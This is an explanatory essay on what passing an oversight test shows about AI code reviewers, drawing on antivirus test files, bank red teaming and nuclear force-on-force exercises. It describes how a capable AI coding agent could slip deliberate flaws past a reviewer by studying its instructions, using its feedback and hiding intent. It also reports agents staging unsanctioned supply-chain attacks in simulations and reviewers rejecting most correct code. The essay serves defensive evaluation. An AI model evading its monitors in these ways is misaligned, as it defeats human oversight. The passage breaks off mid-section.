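# What a passed oversight test shows, and how the difficulty of its test cases decides it

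## What an oversight test is and what passing it can mean

In an oversight test, testers plant known failures and count how many the overseer catches. Airports run such tests when they send dummy weapons through their own X-ray machines. In AI safety, the overseer is a person, an AI model, or a combination of the two, with the job of noticing bad work or bad behaviour. Each planted case is called a probe, and the tester knows the right answer to it in advance. The overseer's detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound cases it flags.

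AI overseers already work on a large scale, mostly on computer code. AI agents write more code than people have time to read, so companies have other AI models read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer checks every proposed code change at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. The worry is that AI agents may introduce flaws, by accident or on purpose. A reviewer can be good at catching accidental flaws and poor at catching sabotage, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting oversight tests.

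### Why testers plant failures

Watching a reviewer at work shows how many flaws it catches but not how many it misses, because a flaw that everyone missed stays unknown until something breaks. *LAVA*, by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, described this problem in 2016 for tools that search programs for security holes. People ranked the tools by how many bugs each one happened to find, and could not measure how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Collecting real bugs to test against was slow (one set of fourteen well-documented bugs had taken about six months to assemble), and a published set soon lost its value as a test, since tool builders could train their tools on it. *LAVA* instead inserts thousands of bugs into real programs automatically, each with an input that triggers it. Since these bugs are known to exist, any that a tool fails to report are certain misses.

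Oversight of AI agents is also hard to test because the most worrying behaviour is rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer model that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted part of the computer where it may work freely. In the paper's snapshot of ordinary use, agents take 10,000 actions, of which 720 go to the reviewer and seven are refused. Seven refusals are too few to learn much about how the reviewer would handle an agent that was about to leak a password. OpenAI measured safety mainly on synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

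Testers can also replay natural failures, which are faults that arose in real work. These cases are realistic, but they include only faults that somebody found. When the reviewer built by OpenAI's code-review team raised a new point about old code, the team couldn't tell from its collection of known issues whether the point was right. Using both kinds of case is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticised code, on bugs that people had deliberately inserted and on naturally occurring bugs that a human had already caught.

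### Sixty planted changes

Suppose AI agents write a company's software, and an AI reviewer checks each change before it goes live. Auditors write 60 changes, each with one flaw, and mix them in with normal work. The reviewer flags all 60, meaning it stops each change and sends it to a human engineer.

The company could take this result to mean that the reviewer is working, that it catches the ordinary mistakes coding agents make, or that it would stop a capable author who wanted to get a flaw through. A company worried about sabotage would most like to make the last claim, but it could be false even with a score of 60 out of 60.

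What matters is how a worse reviewer would have done on the same 60 changes. A pass counts as evidence for a claim only so far as an overseer for which the claim is false would probably have failed. If a feeble reviewer would also have scored 60, then the score gives no reason to think that this reviewer is better than feeble, however many probes the auditors planted. (The numerical version of this argument comes later, in the section on calculating what a pass supports.)

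The kind of weak reviewer that a test must rule out depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the claim is that the reviewer is working, the test must rule out a reviewer that has crashed or is connected to the wrong code. Such a reviewer would flag nothing, so even a glaring flaw is a good enough probe. If the claim is that the reviewer catches ordinary mistakes, the test must rule out one that runs properly but catches only glaring flaws, so the probes have to be mistakes of the kind and subtlety that agents really make. If the claim is that the reviewer catches flaws planted by a capable author, the test must rule out one that catches nearly every honest mistake but misses a flaw designed to escape it, and only probes designed to escape the reviewer can do that.

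Failure is less ambiguous. A reviewer that lets a glaring flaw through has disappointed everybody, whichever sentence they were hoping to write.

### The EICAR file

The simplest test of whether an overseer is running comes from antivirus software. The EICAR test file, named after its publisher, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, is a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus companies have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that ordinary customers wanted to check that they had installed their scanner correctly, or to show colleagues what an alert looks like. It compares giving them real viruses to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

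The file does this job well. Antivirus researchers wrote it in the early 1990s using only characters found on a keyboard, so that a helpdesk operator could read it out over the telephone. People later began using it to compare products, and AMTSO, the standards body for anti-malware testing, eventually published a paper against the practice. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) compares the file to the test button on a smoke detector, and adds that even a beep may not prove the detector is in proper order. Detecting the file shows that a scanner is present and "awake", but not that it can detect any real viruses.

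A scanner reports the EICAR test file if the file begins with exactly those 68 characters, is no longer than 128 characters, and has only blank space after the string. To find malware that nobody has catalogued, a scanner needs other methods, such as watching how a program behaves or running it in isolation. The EICAR string need not exercise any of these methods, so a scanner that recognised only this string would pass. If someone alters a few letters of the string, a good scanner may rightly ignore the file, because it is harmless and no longer the one the companies agreed on.

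Antivirus products have also recognised the EICAR string in practice while missing a real threat. The worm Bat/Bwg.a began with the string, and many products reported it as the harmless test file when it first appeared. The definition of the test file was then tightened in 2003, which is when the limit on its length was added.

Such probes are still useful. AMTSO also describes CloudCar, a harmless file that a product should detect only when it can reach its maker's servers, so the tester knows exactly which fault would cause a miss. The auditors in the example could do something similar with a change that deletes the password check and announces the deletion in a comment. Running this test every morning would be sensible, but catching 60 such changes would show only that the reviewer was switched on.

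### Ordinary mistakes

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers catch real bugs, using 1,000 bug-introducing changes from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change went in, and the other half were found only later. The team gave each change to AI reviewers without mentioning the bug, and counted it as caught if one of the reviewer's five top-ranked comments identified it. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9%. Five months earlier, the best Claude model had caught 47.7%, so newer models may well do better still.

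The source of the bugs made a large difference. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had also caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model, caught 54.7% and 33.4%. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *CR-Bench-v2*, a benchmark they built from bugs reported after the faulty change had gone in. GPT-5 mini caught about a third of them, and no system they tried did better. An evaluator could therefore honestly report that GPT-5 mini catches a third of ordinary bugs or more than half, depending on which bugs the test used. On the private code of one large company, Yang and colleagues saw detection fall by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone.

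By comparison, 60 out of 60 looks odd, because a reviewer that catches seven in ten ordinary bugs would almost never catch 60 in a row. The auditors' flaws were probably easier to spot than the ones agents produce by accident, though the company may have an exceptional reviewer. The auditors should rule out easier flaws before anyone makes a claim about ordinary mistakes.

### An author who wants the flaw to get through

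A person planting a deliberate flaw puts it where they think the reviewer is weakest, whereas ordinary mistakes occur without regard to the reviewer. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by the computer scientists Anderson and Needham, draws this distinction for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to establish each other's identity. Most engineers program what the paper calls Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. A protocol designer faces an opponent who can alter any message, and so is in effect programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Such protocols may consist of only two to five messages, yet experts keep finding holes in well-known ones. Denning and Sacco proposed one in 1982 that let the recipient of a message impersonate its sender, and nobody noticed the flaw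 until 1994.

A detection rate measured on ordinary bugs is an average over many kinds of bug, and a hostile author has no reason to submit a typical mix. Reviewers tend to miss some kinds more than others. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the odds of catching a bug that was visible in the changed lines were 2.6 times the odds of catching one that took wider knowledge of the project to see. An author who has worked out which kinds a reviewer misses can submit only those, so the ordinary rate is not a lower bound on how often the reviewer will catch that author's flaws. The same reviewer that catches 72% of honest mistakes might catch very few of the deliberate ones.

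Probes for this claim therefore need an author who was really trying to beat the reviewer and had about the same skill, knowledge and number of attempts as the opponent the company fears. Testers call a written statement of those things an adversary model.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's action reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an overeager agent was about to do something harmful, such as weakening a security setting. It refused 99.3% of cases in which an outsider had planted malicious instructions in text that the agent read, and it stepped in at some point in 96.1% of cases in a harder set. Despite these high figures, the team warns readers not to treat the reviewer as protection against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make a request that looks innocent, or do its damage through actions inside the sandbox, which the reviewer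 does not check.

### Why the test needs sound cases

There is a much cheaper way to score 60 out of 60. A one-line program that rejects every change would do it.

Real models sometimes behave surprisingly like that program. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models pairs of short programs, one correct and one buggy, and asked whether each met its written requirement. When the prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, accepted none of the buggy programs in two sets of exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. But it also rejected 74.1% of the correct programs in MBPP and 58.5% of those in HumanEval. (Jin and Chen call a rejected correct program a false negative, but it counts as a false positive here because the overseer has flagged sound work.) If the tests had included only buggy programs, GPT-4o would have had a perfect score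 on both sets.

The wording of the prompt changed how readily the model rejected programs. When asked only a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o accepted four buggy HumanEval programs and rejected 43 correct ones. When the prompt also demanded an explanation and a repaired version, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones, 77 more than before. A company guarding something very dangerous might accept the extra false alarms, but it would want to know about them.

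A detection rate is of little use if a reviewer reaches it only by raising more false alarms than users will tolerate. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some detection in their code reviewer to reduce false alarms, reasoning that users bypass a noisy defence. For the same reason, the refusal rates for OpenAI's action reviewer are much more informative alongside its approval rate from the same post, which was 99.1% for real requests to leave the sandbox.

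A low rate of false alarms is also not enough on its own. Pereira and colleagues judged 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

So the auditors should mix sound changes in with the flawed ones and report how often the reviewer flags each kind. Suppose they add 240 sound changes to 60 flawed ones. A reviewer that flags all 60 flawed changes and only five sound ones is impressive, at least if the flaws were hard to find. But if it also flags 200 of the sound ones, catching all 60 mostly reflects how readily it flags any change. The auditors also need to read the flags. The best reviewer in the study by Yang and colleagues wrote about six comments per change, and a reviewer that comments that much can stop a flawed change for a reason unrelated to the flaw. If the supposedly sound changes come from real work, some will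 contain bugs that nobody has noticed yet, so an engineer has to check each apparent false alarm before anybody counts it against the reviewer.

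## Choosing the adversary the test should represent

Nobody can test the claim that a reviewer "would stop a capable author" until someone specifies how capable the author is. The auditors have to decide this before they write any of their 60 planted changes.

Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their computer systems, settle this problem by contract in every job. Before work begins, they and the client agree which systems the testers may attack, for how long, and what is forbidden, such as deceiving staff. They also agree whether the testers begin outside the network or with an ordinary employee's account, and whether they are told only the company's name or given the full source code. These terms describe an attacker, even if nobody has asked whom that attacker resembles. For example, a test that allows five days and provides no account represents an attacker who starts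 without access and gives up within a week.

### Scans, penetration tests and threat-led tests

A company that wants its security tested can buy very different kinds of test. The cheapest is a vulnerability scan, in which a program checks the software and settings it finds against a list of known weaknesses. In an ordinary penetration test, people look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. In a threat-led test, a red team (a group that plays the adversary with the company's permission) imitates particular attackers who might target the company and tries to reach something valuable without anyone noticing.

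| | Vulnerability scan | Ordinary penetration test | Threat-led red-team test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Machines the scanner can reach | Often a single system | The organisation, including its staff and procedures |
| Time | Usually hours | Usually days or weeks | Months |
| Attacker's knowledge | A list of published weaknesses | Whatever the client hands over | Research on the organisation and its likely attackers |
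| What a clean result supports | The scanner found none of the listed weaknesses | These testers found no way in during the time allowed | This team, imitating these attackers, did not reach its targets |

A clean scan is worth having, since many attackers only try published weaknesses, but it is no evidence about an attacker who does anything else. Ordinary penetration tests have similar limits. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guide to threat-led testing, explains that they are useful for finding technical faults, often in one system in isolation, but do not cover a targeted attack on a whole organisation. For example, a tester might show that a bank's payment server is sound without showing whether the security staff would notice an intruder using a clerk's password. This is the important difference for oversight, because only the threat-led test is designed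 to also test the people who watch for intruders.

### Threat-led testing of European banks

TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming. National authorities choose whether to adopt the framework, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires threat-led tests at financial firms that the authorities select. A firm can use TIBER-EU to meet that requirement. The detailed legal rules are in Delegated Regulation 2025/1190.

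A test starts with a threat-intelligence company from outside the bank, which studies which groups might attack the bank and how they work, and gathers what an attacker could learn about it. DORA requires this company to be external even when the bank uses its own staff as testers. This stops the red team from inventing an opponent that suits its skills and the bank from picking one it expects to beat.

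The scenarios are based on the research. A small control team inside the bank selects at least three of them, working with the authority that supervises the test. Each scenario describes an attacker, that attacker's usual methods, and a target among the bank's essential functions, such as payments.

The red team then attacks the bank's live systems. The ECB lists crashes, damage to critical systems and loss of data among the risks. A copy of the systems would be safer, but it would leave out the people and routines that the test is meant to examine. Only the control team knows about the test, so the bank's defenders respond as they would on an ordinary day.

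The regulation sets a minimum of twelve weeks for the attack phase. It also sets minimum experience for an outside red team, which needs a manager with at least five years in this kind of work and at least two more testers with two years each. These rules put a floor under the attacker's patience and skill. (Whether a team with the right experience really tried is a separate matter, which comes up in the section on checking the test designers.)

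Twelve weeks is still short for some real attackers, so if the red team gets stuck, the control team may give it a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets it carry on to the next stage. Without this, strong outer defences would stop the test and nobody would learn anything about the defences behind them. Readers of the results need to know about each leg-up, because a bank whose attackers needed two has done better than one whose attackers needed none.

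After the attack, the bank's defenders learn what happened and replay it step by step with the red team, comparing what the attackers did with what the defenders saw. The bank needs a different fix if no alarm went off than if somebody dismissed one. The auditors of the AI reviewer could do the same for each missed flaw, finding out whether the reviewer never looked at the relevant code or looked at it and judged it harmless.

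At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried it out in line with DORA's requirements. This lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test rather than order another. The attestation does not certify that the bank kept the attackers out. The ECB says a TIBER-EU test does not end in a "pass or fail", and a bank whose attackers reached every target can receive the same attestation as a bank that stopped them all.

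### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses something like a pass mark. It requires every nuclear power plant to be able to defeat a specified attacker, and checks this with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock force attacks the plant and the plant's guards try to stop it.

The specification is the design basis threat, a description of the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. The details are secret, and the NRC revises them from time to time. The NRC's *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, a fact sheet from 2019, says that the agency made the specification tougher after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The design basis threat also limits what a plant must defend against, so a plant can meet the requirement in full and still be open to attackers the specification doesn't cover. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists,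 an American advocacy group, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the agency has never required defences against attack by jets or drones.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first visited the plant, counted its defenders, studied their positions, and tried out attacks on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. In a later week, the mock force carried out the attacks with simulated weapons while a second set of guards protected the real plant. The attackers tried to reach and "destroy" a target set, meaning the smallest group of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or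 the spent fuel.

Unlike the defenders of a European bank, plant staff know when the exercise is coming. They also have time between the two visits to challenge parts of a scenario they consider unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.

Before 2001, plants drew their mock attackers from their own guards, guards from other plants and state police officers. According to the NRC fact sheet, this made the attackers inconsistent. A plant could have looked stronger than another because it had faced a weaker team. The redesigned programme, which began in late 2004, uses mock forces trained to common standards for tactics, fitness and firearms. Nuclear companies and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manage these forces, and inspectors and military advisers oversee them during NRC-run exercises.

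In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel facility. Each should have included two exercises, but bad weather and a lapse in government funding forced three cancellations, leaving 33. The NRC rated 30 of them effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In the marginal exercise, the attackers "destroyed" part of a target set, but the guards stopped them from destroying all of it. An exercise at a power plant is ineffective if the attackers "destroy" a whole target set.

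Thirty good results out of 33 are informative because the mock force sometimes wins, and it used to win often. Lyman recalls that an earlier version of the programme had tested 57 plants by 1998, and that 27 had failed to stop the attackers even though their owners had strengthened security in advance. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the specified threat has changed and the older figure counts plants rather than exercises. But attackers who beat 27 plants could clearly expose a weak one, and two ineffective exercises in 2025 suggest that their successors still can. The 30 good results therefore support the claim that these guards can usually defeat the attacker the NRC specified, in the kinds of scenario the inspectors chose.

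### The NRC's decision of 2026

The NRC will soon stop running these exercises, although its staff advised the commissioners in February 2026 to keep them, with two at each three-yearly inspection. Under the staff's proposal, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), plants could write the detailed scenarios themselves, subject to NRC approval, using targets and attacker attributes that the NRC had picked. The staff also wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and to stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself.

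The commissioners went further in early April. They accepted the larger role for plants and the new way of describing outcomes, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memo that records their decision. They kept one NRC-run exercise per inspection rather than two, along with an NRC inspection of a plant-run exercise. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC is to observe a single plant-run exercise instead. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) describes this as a phase-out by 2028. The NRC's report to Congress places the change after the 2026–2028 cycle, and the staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for it. If the NRC no longer rates outcomes, future reports will probably lack a count like the one for 2025.

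The NRC's public explanation, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), defends the overhaul as a whole. It cites 25 years of experience, an Act of Congress, a presidential order, and the chance to maintain the goals of security inspection with about half the resources. King gives a more specific reason for dropping the labels, saying they had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Simulations and time-outs can also distort the outcome, so a plant may lose for reasons that would not apply in a real attack.

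The NRC staff's background document is less reassuring about giving up the exercises. The staff write that plant security has improved a great deal over two decades, but that the exercises still reveal weaknesses inspectors could not easily find in written plans. Some of those weaknesses turned up at plants that had already been through several inspections.

The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that plants will have a conflict of interest. In its *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and calls them a "stage-managed event". Lyman also considers the change legally dubious. The law requires the Commission to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The industry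 asked for something very similar in the late 1990s, and David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who then led the exercises, dismissed that plan as rubber-stamping.

The objection is strong, at least about the value of the evidence. A plant that runs its own exercise has a reason to want to win and much control over how hard winning will be. Some plants may still set themselves a demanding attack, and NRC observers may notice when one doesn't. But readers of the result would first have to find out how strong the attack was. A common mock force and NRC-written scenarios had largely settled that in advance.

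The staff also plan to limit how many attributes of the design basis threat a single scenario may combine, which has a similar effect. King describes a scoring method that the industry is developing for this purpose. The aim is to keep scenarios challenging but "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". The staff also intend to stop acting out certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. They argue that the limit will make scenarios more realistic by focusing on the most probable attributes, but concede that people may think the exercises no longer test the full threat.

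People would be right about that last point, even if the limit is sensible. Attackers do not adjust their plans to what a private security force can reasonably handle. If testers choose the strength of the attack partly by asking what the defenders can beat, a win is likely and provides little evidence. The auditors of the AI reviewer could easily make the same mistake by throwing out planted flaws that seem unfairly hard.

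### An adversary model for the code reviewer

To write an adversary model, the company first has to decide which attackers it is worried about. One candidate is the coding agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will use. Because these were simulations, the finding does not show that any agent has done this to an employer. But in a company where agents write the software, they have more opportunities to tamper with it than any other author.

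A short model for the 60 planted changes might read like this:

> The author is an AI agent as capable as the best coding model we expect to use in the next six months. It knows which model reviews its work and has read that model's instructions, but it cannot alter them. It can submit up to 100 flawed changes. After each one, it learns whether the reviewer flagged it and reads the reviewer's comments. It is willing to do honest work for weeks before it submits a flawed change.

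Every sentence in it could have been weaker, and would then have described an easier test.

The company should match the skill of the test's adversary to the strongest adversary it expects, not the average one, because the strongest is the one it is worried about. If two of its own engineers write the flaws, the test represents an adversary with their level of skill, and a model that writes better code than they do may also hide flaws better.

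**Knowledge of the reviewer.** Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its secret keys, and a similar assumption is a reasonable starting point for an oversight test. Coding agents may be able to read the reviewer's instructions, and the agent that wrote the code may even be a copy of the reviewer's model, in which case it can predict fairly well what the reviewer will notice.

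**Number of attempts.** An author with many attempts can get a flaw past even a reviewer that catches nearly all of them. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of the author's flaws and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* flaws gets through is 1 − *d*ⁿ. A reviewer that catches 95% of flaws will miss at least one of 20 about 64% of the time. At a detection rate of 99%, that chance falls to 18% for 20 flaws but rises to 63% for 100. Real attempts are not independent, so an author who learns from failure will do better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps submitting a kind of flaw that the reviewer always recognises will never succeed.

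The company has some control over how many attempts the adversary gets. An employee caught planting a flaw would lose their job, so a human saboteur may get only one attempt. When a reviewer finds a bug in a coding agent's change, the agent gets to fix it and submit again, because everyone assumes it made an honest mistake. If the company investigated suspicious flaws as possible sabotage, its adversary would have fewer attempts, and the auditors could justifiably use a lower number in the model.

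Code review gives a hostile author an unusual amount of feedback after each attempt, because reviewers' comments are meant to tell the author what is wrong. If the auditors submit all 60 flaws at once and see the results only at the end, the test represents an adversary who learns nothing along the way, and few authors inside the company would be in that position.

**Patience.** Human attackers get bored and cost money, but AI has weakened both limits. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI is making attackers faster and more persistent while lowering their costs. The agency added that the weaknesses they were exploiting were not new, which suggests that many of these attackers are persistent rather than highly skilled. The company may want a second adversary model that represents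 an author of middling skill who never stops trying, since a reviewer could do well against a few expertly made flaws and still miss one among many mediocre ones.

A test against the adversary in the box would be expensive, and many companies will run a weaker one. They can still report a useful result if they claim only what their test showed. For example, a company could report that "the reviewer caught all 60 flaws that two of our engineers wrote in a week without access to the reviewer's comments."

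### Opponents who adapt

The easiest way to test an overseer repeatedly is to run the same set of attacks each time. A fixed set is good for comparing two overseers or checking that an update did no damage. It is much worse at representing a real adversary, who will usually try something else after a failed attack.

An opponent who adapts can try every attack in a fixed set and change the ones that fail. With enough attempts and feedback, they should do at least as well as the fixed set, and they often do far better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

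Nuclear regulators have faced the same choice. In the NRC's own exercises, inspectors have written new scenarios after studying each plant's defences. The US Department of Energy, which tests security at government nuclear sites, instead picks from a catalogue of approved scenarios for each site. According to NRC staff, a team at the site develops the catalogue, and a scenario stays in it until it no longer applies. A catalogue makes exercises easier to plan and results easier to compare over the years, but it also gives defenders a chance to become good at those particular scenarios.

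The auditors could make their own test adaptive without writing many more changes. Instead of 60 unrelated flaws, they might choose ten things a hostile author would want to achieve and allow up to six attempts at each, revising after every failure. They would then report how many of the ten aims succeeded and how many attempts each took. A reviewer that caught every attempt would have caught 60 flaws, as before, but the result would be considerably more impressive.

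### How long a pass lasts

Even a well-chosen adversary goes out of date. AISI tests how well AI models attack computers in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. According to AISI, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the next best model completed 16 steps on average.

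AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models broke in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

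If Zero Energy had been a real company's network and the owner had used GPT-5.6 Sol to attack it, every attack would have failed and the owner would have received a clean report. After GPT-6 Astra came out, that report would still be accurate about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would be nearly useless for predicting what the next attacker could do, even though the network hadn't changed.

The AISI result is about attackers, not overseers. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the model's use for hacking. A good monitor might have caught the intrusion. The result still matters for oversight because it shows how quickly attackers are improving. A reviewer that passed a test against last spring's best model has not faced anything like this autumn's.

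A pass with plenty of margin should remain valid for longer as models improve. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra on finding new weaknesses in real software and hardware, with challenges in four grades of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and 17% and 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, Elite. Evidence that something withstood Sol would therefore be much weaker now if it came from the easy grade, but so far no weaker if it came from the Elite grade.

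These changes are fast compared with formal testing schedules. European banks normally go through a TIBER-EU test every three years, mostly because of the cost, and the NRC's cycle is also three years. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length would grow about 200-fold in three years. The trend may well not continue so steadily, but even if progress were much slower, a three-year-old pass would be a weak basis for confidence.

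How quickly a pass expires also depends on which adversary the test represents. Criminals who want a model without safeguards mostly have to wait for one that anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, though AISI cautions that open models may not keep up with the most recent jumps. That delay gives a company some time to retest against outsiders. It gets no such delay with its own coding agents, because it will probably want the newest model as soon as it comes out. The agents are the adversary in this case, so as soon as the company upgrades them, the 60 old changes no longer represent the author the reviewer has to stop.

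## Writing planted cases that match real failures

Once the auditors have an adversary model, they know whom to imitate, but they still have to produce 60 flawed changes. They could reuse past flaws, add flaws to sound code, or ask an AI model to write them. If the overseer's job is to judge a whole AI model rather than single changes, they could also train a model to misbehave and test whether the overseer notices.

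Each method tends to make planted cases easier or harder to catch than real failures, usually unintentionally. This matters most for the claim that the reviewer catches ordinary mistakes.

### Replaying known failures

Auditors can put a bug that once caused trouble back into the code and see whether the reviewer notices it. Such bugs are realistic, but a collection of them favours existing methods because it includes only bugs that someone has already found. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) warn that testing new automated bug-finding tools on old bugs may reward small improvements on the tools that found those bugs.

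An AI reviewer may also have seen the bug before, since models learn from public code and discussions of it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems looked for security holes in real open-source software and repaired them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the final in August 2025 contained 63 vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on historical ones, so that the AI systems could not simply recall the answers.

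Rewriting an old bug makes it somewhat less realistic, because the new version reflects the rewriter's idea of what mattered in the original. A company's private incidents keep more of their realism, because auditors can replay them almost unchanged as long as the reviewer's maker has never trained on them.

### Planted bugs near well-used code

The most striking evidence that planted flaws can be too easy comes from tests of fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. Most of the planted bugs came from LAVA, the automatic bug-inserting system from the first section, and three of LAVA's inventors were on the team.

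Sixteen of the targets came from a bug-finding competition called Rode0day. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in these targets, and most of the bugs they missed were of a type that may have been impossible to trigger. Three of the same targets also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported publicly, and the fuzzers found none of these.

Zero out of 50 somewhat overstates the difference. Seventeen of the real bugs, all in a program called tcpdump, appear only when a user starts the program with options that the experiment did not use, so no fuzzer could have reached them. Most of the real bugs are also visible only with a memory checker, which the team had left off because the planted bugs crash the program without one. In a later experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers found three of the four real bugs in a program called file, but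 only occasionally and never more than one in a day-long run.

Even so, the planted bugs were clearly easier to find, and Bundt and colleagues identified their location as a likely reason. LAVA runs a program on a sample input, records which code runs, and inserts its bugs along that route. This lets it supply an input that triggers each bug, but it also keeps the bugs close to code that is easy to reach. The team defined a program's "main path" as the steps from one block of code to another that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. In the three targets that also had real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step from this path.

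The real bugs were further from the main path than the planted ones. Two of the real bugs in the program `file` lay behind at least two functions off the main path. In the database program SQLite, the inputs that trigger the known bugs run through 10,454 blocks of code, and no fuzzer reached 3,507 of those blocks.

The team had tried to make some of the planted bugs harder to find. An early LAVA bug is triggered when one number in the input matches a constant *C*, so they wrote bugs that needed three numbers to satisfy an equation such as *xy* − *z* = *C*. Several fuzzers avoided most of the difficulty by setting *x* and *y* to zero, which left only one number to find. The older type of bug had an even simpler shortcut, because the program itself contains the constants. A fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without a list of the constants and 655 with it. We can't infer much from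 either result about how AFL would do on real bugs.

Auditors who plant flaws by hand run a similar risk. They will probably choose files they understand, which tend to be the central, well-documented ones. Reviewers probably do better on those files too, but natural failures also turn up in old code that nobody has opened for years.

### Inserted bugs that were harder than real ones

OpenAI's CriticGPT study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. Its models are long out of date, but the way the team made and compared its bugs is still instructive. The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of most of the code. After inserting a bug, they described it as if they had caught it in review, which gave the team a known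 right answer.

For comparison, the team collected natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low and identified a clear problem in. Reviewers more often wrote a complete critique of the natural bugs than of the inserted ones, which were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

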